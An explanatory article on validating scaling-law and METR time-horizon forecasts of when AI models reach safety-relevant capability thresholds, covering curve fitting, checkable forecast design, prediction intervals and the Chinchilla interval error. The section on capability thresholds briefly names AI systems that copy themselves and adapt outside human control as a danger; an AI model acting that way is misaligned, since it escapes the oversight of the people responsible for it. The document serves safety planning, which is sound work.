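# Out-of-sample validation of scaling-law forecasts for AI capability thresholds

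## Scaling-law fits and capability thresholds

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates an AI model's performance to the computing power used to train it, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training text. Developers use these curves to estimate the results of a large, expensive training run from small, cheap ones. Some researchers use the term more loosely to include trends in performance against release date. In AI safety, the curves are used mainly for early warning. A forecaster extends the curve to a worrying level of ability to estimate how much more computing power, or how much time, it will take to get there. Out-of-sample validation tests whether such a forecast is reliable by comparing it with the performance of models that were not used to fit the curve.

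### From compute to loss

Classical scaling laws concern loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.5 to about 8%. The usual formula is:

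L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications the hardware performs. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) use the common estimate that C is about six times the product of the parameter count and the number of training tokens. L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the floor, the loss that would remain after unlimited training because text is partly unpredictable. A scales the gap between L(C) and E, and the exponent α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows.

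With the invented values E = 2, A = 100 and α = 0.1, the gap between the loss and E is 1 at 10^20 FLOPs, so the loss is 3. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. The loss therefore falls to 2.79 at 10^21 FLOPs, 2.63 at 10^22 and 2.50 at 10^23, which means that halving the gap takes about a thousand times as much compute.

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the gap multiplies the compute by 2^(1/α), so the compute required depends heavily on the exponent α. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on preparing training text, allows exponents from 0.05 to 0.60 in its fits. Halving the gap takes about three times the compute at an exponent of 0.60 and about a million times at 0.05.

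The formula also holds only over a range. Zhao and Ren describe a plateau at the small end, where a model has learned too little for extra data to help much, and another at the floor. The gap follows a straight line on logarithmic axes between these plateaus. A new data mix or training method can shift both the floor and the slope, so a fitted exponent applies only to one family of models over the measured range.

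### From loss to a benchmark score

A safety team cannot read from a loss of 2.5 whether a model can find holes in a bank's software. Lower loss does not even reliably mean better performance on tasks, as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, point out. Forecasters therefore often add a second step, from loss to the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Scores run between a bottom, such as the result of pure guessing, and a ceiling, so the natural functional form, or type of equation, is an S-curve. One version is the logistic curve:

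accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

In this equation b is the score from guessing, a is the distance from there to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which a model has covered half that distance, and k sets the steepness. For a four-option multiple-choice test, suppose that b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.6 and k = 10. The invented losses from above then give these scores:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy |
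|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3.00 | 26% |
| 10^21 | 2.79 | 34% |
| 10^22 | 2.63 | 57% |
| 10^23 | 2.50 | 80% |
| 10^24 | 2.40 | 91% |

Loss falls by less with each row, while accuracy barely changes at first and then rises steeply. The top row alone gives little reason to expect the results in the fourth.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this step: that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task, and that a logistic curve describes the relationship. The first looks weaker, because two models with equal average loss can differ a good deal in chemistry or programming if their developers chose different training text. Errors in the predicted loss also lead to errors in the predicted score, a problem that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) calls the compounding of errors. Some forecasters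 instead fit accuracy directly to compute, which can work once models score above chance, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

A general ability score can replace loss. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale so that models remain comparable after older tests become too easy. The scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index uses only benchmark scores, not compute or release date.

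The index relates ability to benchmark scores through the same kind of S-curve, in which a model's expected score is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because the curves differ in steepness, the same gain in general ability can look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another. In an example from Epoch AI, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but as a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

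### One recipe, many developers or the calendar

The models used to fit a curve affect what it can forecast. The cleanest data come from a developer who keeps the architecture, data and training method the same and varies only the scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues used a set of models like this, called Delphi, which covers twelve compute budgets from 3×10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs, with models of 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Every budget except the largest has three models that differ only in their random starting point, so comparing their scores shows how much of a score is due to chance.

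A single-recipe fit can forecast the performance of the next, larger model of the same recipe before it is trained. The forecast is stated in terms of compute, so it doesn't give a date. It also applies only to models trained with that recipe. The Delphi models have only been pretrained, which is the first and longest phase of training, whereas commercial models are trained further, which can change what they can do. Training a series of models for such a fit is also expensive, and Ruan and colleagues note that many scaling studies fit only three to five models of one family.

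Ruan and colleagues used an observational fit, which relies on models that other people have already trained and released. Such a fit is difficult because developers get different amounts of ability from the same amount of compute. The researchers collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying scores that could account for all the results. One general score explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three scores explained about 97%. Within each family, the general score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. The lines differed between families, but the researchers proposed that a single S-curve could predict any model's performance on a harder task from its underlying scores, regardless of who built it.

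An observational fit can forecast a model's score on a difficult test from its scores on easier ones. It can include models such as GPT-4, whose developer never published the training compute, and it covers many more models than any one laboratory's series of models trained at increasing scale. But it cannot be used to predict how much compute a new training recipe will need, because the relationship between compute and capability for the new model family is unknown until someone has trained a few of its models.

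Neither kind of fit gives a date, so forecasters plot performance against calendar time. The most widely used measure of performance is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to find the task length at which each model's chance of success fell to 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

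Kwa and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over that period it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

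A date trend is a scaling law only in a loose sense, because the date stands in for everything that grew alongside it, including compute, data, research ideas and money. The slope holds only while their combined effect stays the same. On the ECI, the slope has changed. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that feature gained 6 points a year. Extending the 6-point slope from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives about 142 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. The newer slope may be changing too. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, placed above the earlier trend for reasoning models, though they cautioned that it was one data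 point.

Time-horizon estimates also depend on the tasks used to measure them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models were largely the same, and most of the change came from the tasks. Equal steps on the time-horizon scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

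The time-horizon measure has too few tasks at the top of its range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the 228-task suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

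### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safety measures. Kwa and colleagues consider dangers such as AI systems that could develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Many developers of frontier models (those at or near the best performance available) have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide which protections a model needs, though company policies and laws differ in the details.

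Testing a model and building protections both take time. A METR time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, even after years of practice. Better security against theft of the model, or filters that catch dangerous requests without blocking harmless ones, can take far longer. If that work takes nine months and time horizons double every 131 days, the frontier horizon grows more than fourfold in the meantime. A developer that starts the work only when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold will have to either hold the model back for those months or run it without adequate protection.

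A forecast lets the developer start preparing earlier. A forecast expressed in compute is useful before a particular training run, and van Adrichem and colleagues want better scaling laws partly so that safety teams can anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. A forecast expressed as a crossing date, the date at which the forecast curve reaches the threshold, is useful for planning staff, budgets and regulation. A forecast that places the crossing too late leaves too little time to prepare, and one that places it too early ties up money and people who could have worked on a more pressing danger.

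### Why a threshold forecast has to extrapolate

Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes close to the measured points. Interpolating means reading the curve between those points, and extrapolating means reading it beyond them. With the Delphi models, an estimate for 5×10^20 FLOPs is an interpolation, because measurements on both sides constrain the curve. An estimate for 10^25 FLOPs is an extrapolation to a hundred times the compute of the largest model. No measurements constrain the curve beyond that point, so the estimate depends on the functional form and on small errors in the fitted constants.

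Zhao and Ren show that the effect of uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation distance. As an invented example, suppose the largest measured model is at 10^20 FLOPs and the true exponent is 0.11 rather than the forecast's 0.10. At 10^22 FLOPs, the loss is then about 0.03 lower than forecast. Because that point lies on the steep part of the S-curve, the accuracy is 62% instead of 57%.

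Choosing the wrong functional form can cause larger forecast errors. METR notes that the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. Data from that side alone fit both a trend that keeps doubling and one that will soon level off, and tiny differences in the measurements can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

A forecast of when models will first reach a threshold is always an extrapolation, because none of the measured models has reached it yet. A developer behind the frontier is slightly better off, since it can use competitors' models above the threshold to learn the shape of the S-curve there. It must still extrapolate its own recipe's results beyond its largest training run.

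Abilities that small models lack altogether are the hardest to forecast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Delphi models score at the noise floor until 10^22 FLOPs, and the 10^23 model solves 25.9%. A forecaster with scores only from the smaller models would have had an almost flat line to extrapolate.

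## Specifying a forecast that can be checked

A forecast can be checked against later models only if the forecaster decided beforehand what would count as wrong. "AI will soon be able to do a full day's programming" can't be proved wrong, because "soon" has no end date and a model can always finish some day-long jobs but not others. A forecaster who waits for the results before choosing the benchmark, model and deadline can usually find a combination that makes the forecast look right.

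### A vague forecast made checkable

The table shows one way someone could have turned that sentence into a checkable forecast at the end of January 2026, when METR had just published its estimates for the 228-task suite. The forecast is hypothetical but uses a real measure.

| What to fix | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | 50% time horizon on METR's 228-task suite, all tasks included |
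| Threshold value | 8 hours |
| Predictor | Release date |
| Forecast origin | 31 January 2026 |
| Forecast distance | Six months, to 31 July 2026 |
| Population | The best publicly released model from any developer |
| Elicitation level | METR's usual procedure, with the tools METR selects |
| Error measure | Brier score for the probability, doublings for the predicted horizon |
| Settlement rule | METR's point estimates as they stand on 30 September 2026; void if METR has measured no model from the period |

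The forecast then reads: "There is an 85% probability that at least one model released to the public between 1 February and 31 July 2026 will have a 50% time horizon of 8 hours or more on the 228-task suite, according to METR's estimates as of 30 September 2026."

The measured quantity needs the most detail. METR models the chance p that an AI completes a task that takes people time t as follows:

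log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is small, the 80% horizon lies far below the 50% horizon. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart in February 2026. The model's 50% horizon was 12 hours and its 80% horizon was little more than one hour, so it could do a full day's programming at a 50% success rate but fell far short of that at 80%.

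The choice of tasks can also affect whether a forecast comes true. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, below the 8-hour threshold. The drop came almost entirely from removing a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Specifying "all tasks included" in January therefore determines whether this model counts as reaching the threshold.

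Release date is a suitable measure of forecast distance for an outside forecaster. A developer planning its own next run would use compute instead and give the distance as a multiple, such as ten times the compute of the largest model in the fit. In either case, the distance should cover the time needed for the preparations the forecast is meant to prompt.

The forecast origin limits which information a fit can use, as well as which models it can include. If METR corrects an old estimate in March, a fit dated January shouldn't use the corrected figure, even though the model is from the year before.

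A forecast should be tested on the same kind of models it was fitted to. A curve fitted to record-setting models predicts the next record, so it will look too optimistic if it is tested against average releases. The record also depends on which models anyone has measured. METR warns readers not to treat its list as complete, and after its May 2026 update the list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A correct forecast can look wrong if the leading model hasn't been measured, so the settlement rule should cover that case.

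Elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full ability, can change a score even when the model stays the same. METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps), then runs the larger test set. When METR replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with an open-source framework called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks under both. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is noise between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria.

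The last two rows of the table concern scoring. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 85% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a predicted horizon, it makes more sense to measure errors in doublings than in hours. If the outcome is 8 hours, predictions of 4 and 16 hours are each one doubling off, though in hours the second error is twice the first. The two months between the deadline and the settlement date give METR time to test models released in late July.

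### Some measures are easier to forecast than others

A forecaster can often choose among several measures of the same ability, and these can differ greatly in how closely they track model scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied this on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks with five families of language models.

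On such a test, the evaluator typically reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the likeliest one as its answer. The score comes out of a chain of calculations:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next.
2. Turn the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, so that the options add up to 1.
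4. Score the question 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, and 0 otherwise.

At each step of the chain, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlation between each question's score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stayed the same. The share fell to 40% at the third step and fell further at the final step, accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

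Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to forecast because it also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the first spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If the second puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Probability on the wrong options also tends to rise with compute, presumably because a better model puts less of it on text that could not be an answer. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

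Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over hundreds of questions, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. They also tried a smoother score, the Brier score, applied to the model's probabilities for the options. It followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but it could not restore the link to compute that was lost at the third step, since it also depends on the wrong options.

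These correlations come from models already measured, the largest with 13 billion parameters, so they don't measure the error in forecasts of larger models. They also may not apply to programming tasks, which have no fixed list of wrong options. They are still a reason to forecast the probability of the correct answer alongside accuracy, and to expect larger errors on accuracy. Accuracy forecasts remain necessary because a safety threshold concerns what a model gets right. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but they leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate at larger scales.

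Whether progress seems to be speeding up can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have focused much of their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed one. A forecaster who uses a programming benchmark to represent AI ability in general may project a trend that other abilities don't follow.

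### When the measure changes

METR's change of task suite in January 2026 shows how a forecast can come true or fail without any change in the models. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and most of these had human times that were estimated rather than measured. The estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach three hours would therefore have been wrong on the old suite and right on the new one.

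The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to a factor of 6.9. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not remeasure the models from before 2023 and both versions of the trend share their first three points. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

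Changes in the analysis can have similar effects. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the results of Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

Estimated growth rates are more stable than estimated levels under changes of this kind. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a reason to forecast the growth rate when the decision allows it. However, a threshold is a level, so a threshold forecast still depends on the less stable estimate.

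A forecast should therefore name the versions of the task suite and analysis code it relies on, and say what happens if the evaluator retires them. One option is to choose a few older models in advance for comparison. If the evaluator measures them on both the old and new suites, the forecast carries over if their scores barely change and is void if they change by more than a stated factor. METR remeasured 14 models, which would have allowed such a check.

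A suite can also run out of hard tasks. In a progress report, METR (2026) described the 228-task suite as nearly saturated by February 2026. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted its notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

This ceiling makes some well-specified forecasts hard to settle. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published one on 14 January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited it less than two months later because it already looked too low. The median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecast was better specified than most, with a named measure, a date and a spread, but nearly all of the range between those percentiles lies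 above 16 hours, where the suite's measurements can't distinguish 20 hours from 35. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which is below the ceiling, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster can treat all values above the ceiling as one outcome and give a probability for "more than 16 hours".

Adding longer tasks to a test suite lets it measure higher levels of capability, but it also creates a new measure. METR added some longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). A forecast written for the 228-task suite can't be checked against the new tasks without a way to convert between the two measures.

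### Equal ratios are not equal steps

A straight line on METR's chart treats each doubling of human time as the same amount of progress. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen tested this with the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. METR's equation assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise at different speeds but never fall:

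log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds little difficulty.

To check that the extra flexibility wasn't fitting noise, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. Their estimates were more accurate than those from a straight-line version on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models. Forecasts that start from today's frontier are therefore more reliable than the flat stretch might suggest, but the early part of the historical trend is harder to interpret.

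The greater risk is in extrapolating beyond the data. Fithian and Nguyen see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve could flatten or steepen there. A forecast of a one-month horizon assumes that the line stays straight. Forecasting the ability score α and converting it to hours in a separate step can keep this assumption visible. Little would be lost, because the rescaled ability scores follow METR's published horizons almost exactly.

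### From a worded threshold to a number

Companies and regulators usually describe capability thresholds in words, so a forecaster has to choose a measurable proxy. The AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July) shows how much can go wrong in choosing one. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

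The slope of a capability index is a natural proxy for the first condition. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, reported progress on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra describes the result as about twice the pace of the previous twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate can't establish whether the condition is met. The choice of comparison period could also change the answer, since a faster earlier period gives a smaller ratio.

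The second condition calls for a judgement about causes, so it has no curve to extrapolate. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its conclusion. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read the report and the policy as showing that it already had. A forecast that only named the threshold would have left people arguing about whether it had come true. In April 2026 Anthropic also added a clearer definition after readers found the old one unclear, though it described the change as minor. A forecast should quote the threshold and give the policy's version number.

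Forecasts are also hard to check when the evidence is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't settle a forecast about an internal index, so the forecast needs either a public measure or a named body that has access and agrees to announce the outcome.

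Time horizons are public, but they are a proxy that covers a narrow kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its human completion times and type of task. Research also requires judgement that automatic scoring does not measure. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November update had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, even as scores on checkable tasks kept rising.

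The forecaster can express this gap using probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the proxy reaches its value by the deadline, a 60% chance that the threshold as worded is met if it does, and a 10% chance that the threshold is met if it doesn't. The probability of meeting the threshold is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. Reporting only the 80% would treat the proxy as the threshold. Later measurements can test the 80%, but the 60% and the 10% rest on an argument about how well the proxy represents the danger. Readers can dispute that argument only if the forecaster writes it down.

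### Putting the forecast on record

A public record should let a stranger repeat the forecast and settle it without asking the author. It needs the full wording, the probability or range, the code for the fit, and a copy of the data as they stood at the forecast origin, rather than a link to a live page that will change. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, which makes this easy for time horizons. The record should also mention other curves or benchmarks the forecaster tried and rejected, since a forecast chosen from twenty attempts deserves less trust than one that was the only one tried.

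The forecaster should post the record somewhere that dates it and keeps earlier versions. A company that can't reveal a forecast yet can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that anyone can recompute once the file is released to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The company should also deposit the file with an outside body, because otherwise it could choose never to release the forecasts that failed.

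New evidence often arrives before the deadline, as it did for Cotra within weeks. The forecaster should then publish a second forecast with a new origin and leave the first in place, so that both can be scored.

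## Why error on the fitted data understates forecast error

A forecast needs a range as well as a central value, and the easiest way to estimate that range is from the in-sample error, the gap between the curve and the points used to fit it. This is usually smaller than the out-of-sample error, the gap between the curve's predictions and points not used to fit or choose it. A curve that passes within 2% of every model so far may therefore miss the next one by more than 2%.

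In-sample error is small partly because the constants were fitted to make it small. An error in the slope produces a larger forecast error the further the forecast extends, and each new model adds noise. The forecaster may also have chosen the functional form after looking at the data, or the process behind the data may change. A textbook formula accounts for the fitting of the constants, the slope error and the noise, provided the functional form is right and the process stays the same.

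### The prediction variance of a straight line

Suppose that each training run gives a measurement y = a + bx + e, where x is the logarithm of compute and e is random noise with standard deviation σ, independent from run to run. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the n points. That line always passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ), so its prediction is:

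ŷ(x) = ȳ + b̂(x − x̄)

Here b̂ is the estimated slope. The error of a forecast for a new run at x* has three parts:

- The new run has its own noise, with variance σ².
- The average height ȳ contains noise from the old runs, with variance σ²/n.
- The estimated slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the old runs from x̄. The forecast multiplies the slope error by x* − x̄, which gives a variance of σ²(x* − x̄)²/Sxx.

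These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The forecaster doesn't know σ and puts an estimate, s, in its place:

prediction variance = s²[1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)²/Sxx]

The forecaster calculates s² by dividing the sum of squared gaps by n − 2 rather than n. Fitting the line's two constants to these points also fits some of their noise, so the fitted line lies closer to them than the true line does, and the smaller divisor corrects for that. The usual in-sample error is the root-mean-square gap, which uses n as the divisor and so equals s√((n − 2)/n).

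More runs shrink the last two terms in the brackets, but the 1 stays. It belongs in a prediction interval, which estimates where the next measurement will fall, but not in a confidence interval for the curve, which estimates only where the true line lies.

For time horizons, the noise in a new point is large. METR (2026) reports that the error bars on a model's horizon have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, and are wider for models such as Claude Opus 4.5. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2 is one doubling, so a model exactly on the trend could appear more than four months ahead or behind. Part of this error is common to all models because they tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A common error shifts the whole line without adding to the scatter around it, so it doesn't show up in the in-sample error.

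### Six runs and a forecast at a hundred times the compute

Suppose there are six runs at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where each step is half an order of magnitude of compute (about 3.2 times). The forecast is for x = 9, which is 100 times the compute of the largest run. The mean x̄ is 2.5, and Sxx, the sum of squared deviations from the mean, is 17.5.

The in-sample error is s√(4/6), or 0.82s. A forecaster who takes this for the standard deviation of the forecast error, and goes 1.96 standard deviations either way, gets a 95% band of ±1.6s. The formula gives much more:

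s²[1 + 1/6 + 6.5²/17.5] = s²[1 + 0.17 + 2.41] = 3.58s²

The standard deviation is therefore 1.89s. Because s is estimated from only six points, the right multiplier is 2.78 (from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom) rather than 1.96, and the band is ±5.3s. The naive band is less than a third as wide and would contain the result about 55% of the time instead of 95%, even if the true relationship were straight.

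Now suppose the forecaster isn't sure that the relationship is straight and adds a term in x². The same kind of calculation, with one more constant to estimate, gives these 95% bands:

| Forecast at | Compute relative to the largest run | Straight line | With an x² term |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2.5 | Middle of the data | ±3.0s | ±3.8s |
| x = 6 | 3.2 times | ±3.8s | ±6.5s |
| x = 7 | 10 times | ±4.2s | ±10s |
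| x = 9 | 100 times | ±5.3s | ±21s |

If y is a benchmark score and s is 2 percentage points, the naive band at x = 9 is about ±3 points, the straight-line band is about ±11, and the band with curvature is about ±43. The last band is so wide that the six runs can barely support a forecast at that distance.

The band is so wide because six points only weakly constrain the curvature. Changing the curvature by one standard error moves the fitted curve at most 0.55s from the best straight line at any of the six runs, which is too little to notice on a chart. A significance test would usually not detect it either, because with so few points the estimated curvature must exceed three standard errors to be significant. At x = 9, however, the same change moves the forecast by 6.4s, more than the ±5.3s allowed for a straight line.

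### The interval in the Chinchilla paper

The calculation above assumes that the forecaster has worked out the uncertainty correctly. In one of the best-known papers on scaling laws, that went wrong. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. One of their methods fitted this formula:

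L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula implies that the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, where C is training compute and a = β/(α + β). If a is 0.5, model size and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. The Chinchilla paper gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the narrow interval published for a implausible. They recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, and refitted the formula. To measure the uncertainty, they used the bootstrap. They drew 240 runs at random from the set, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula, repeating this 4,000 times to see how much the estimates varied. The 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide,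 roughly 50 times the published width. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so one 50 times narrower would need 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

One of the original paper's lead authors then explained the cause. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. This also happened in the bootstrap, so the constants hardly moved from their starting values and every bootstrap refit gave nearly the same answer. The fault affected the central estimate too. At Chinchilla's scale, the published formula recommended about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gave about 20, which agrees with the paper's other two methods and with how the team trained the model.

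Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, answered the objection that reading values off a chart had added noise and widened the new interval. They decoded 115 runs from the drawing instructions stored in the original paper's file, which are far more precise than readings by eye. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, still more than 40 times as wide as the published one, around a central value of about 0.50. They also reproduced the narrow interval by starting every bootstrap refit from the finished fit, a common way to save time. A forecaster can check for this fault by repeating a few refits from very different starting values.

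Even a bootstrap that works properly gives only a confidence interval for the fitted curve. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that refitting resampled data measures how much the fitted curves vary. This variation shrinks as the number of runs grows, and it excludes both the noise in a new run and any constant offset from a wrong formula. They instead build prediction intervals from errors on later runs (see the section on prediction intervals).

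### Extra constants always improve the fit

Adding the x² term to the six-run example makes the forecast far less certain, but the curve looks like a better fit on a chart. For a least-squares fit of p constants to n runs, the in-sample error is typically about σ√((n − p)/n). If the true relationship is a straight line, this error falls from 0.82σ for the line to 0.71σ for the quadratic. With six constants it reaches zero, because the curve can pass through all six points, noise included.

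METR's standard analysis of its task data gives each AI model its own slope for how fast success falls as tasks get longer. A simpler version uses one slope for all models, and it can't fit the data more closely because it is a special case of the standard analysis. But when Fithian and Nguyen predicted tasks they had left out of the fit, the common slope did better on eleven of twelve scores. Similarly, the flexible curves METR fitted separately to each model did not beat the common slope, whereas the single flexible curve Fithian and Nguyen used for all models did.

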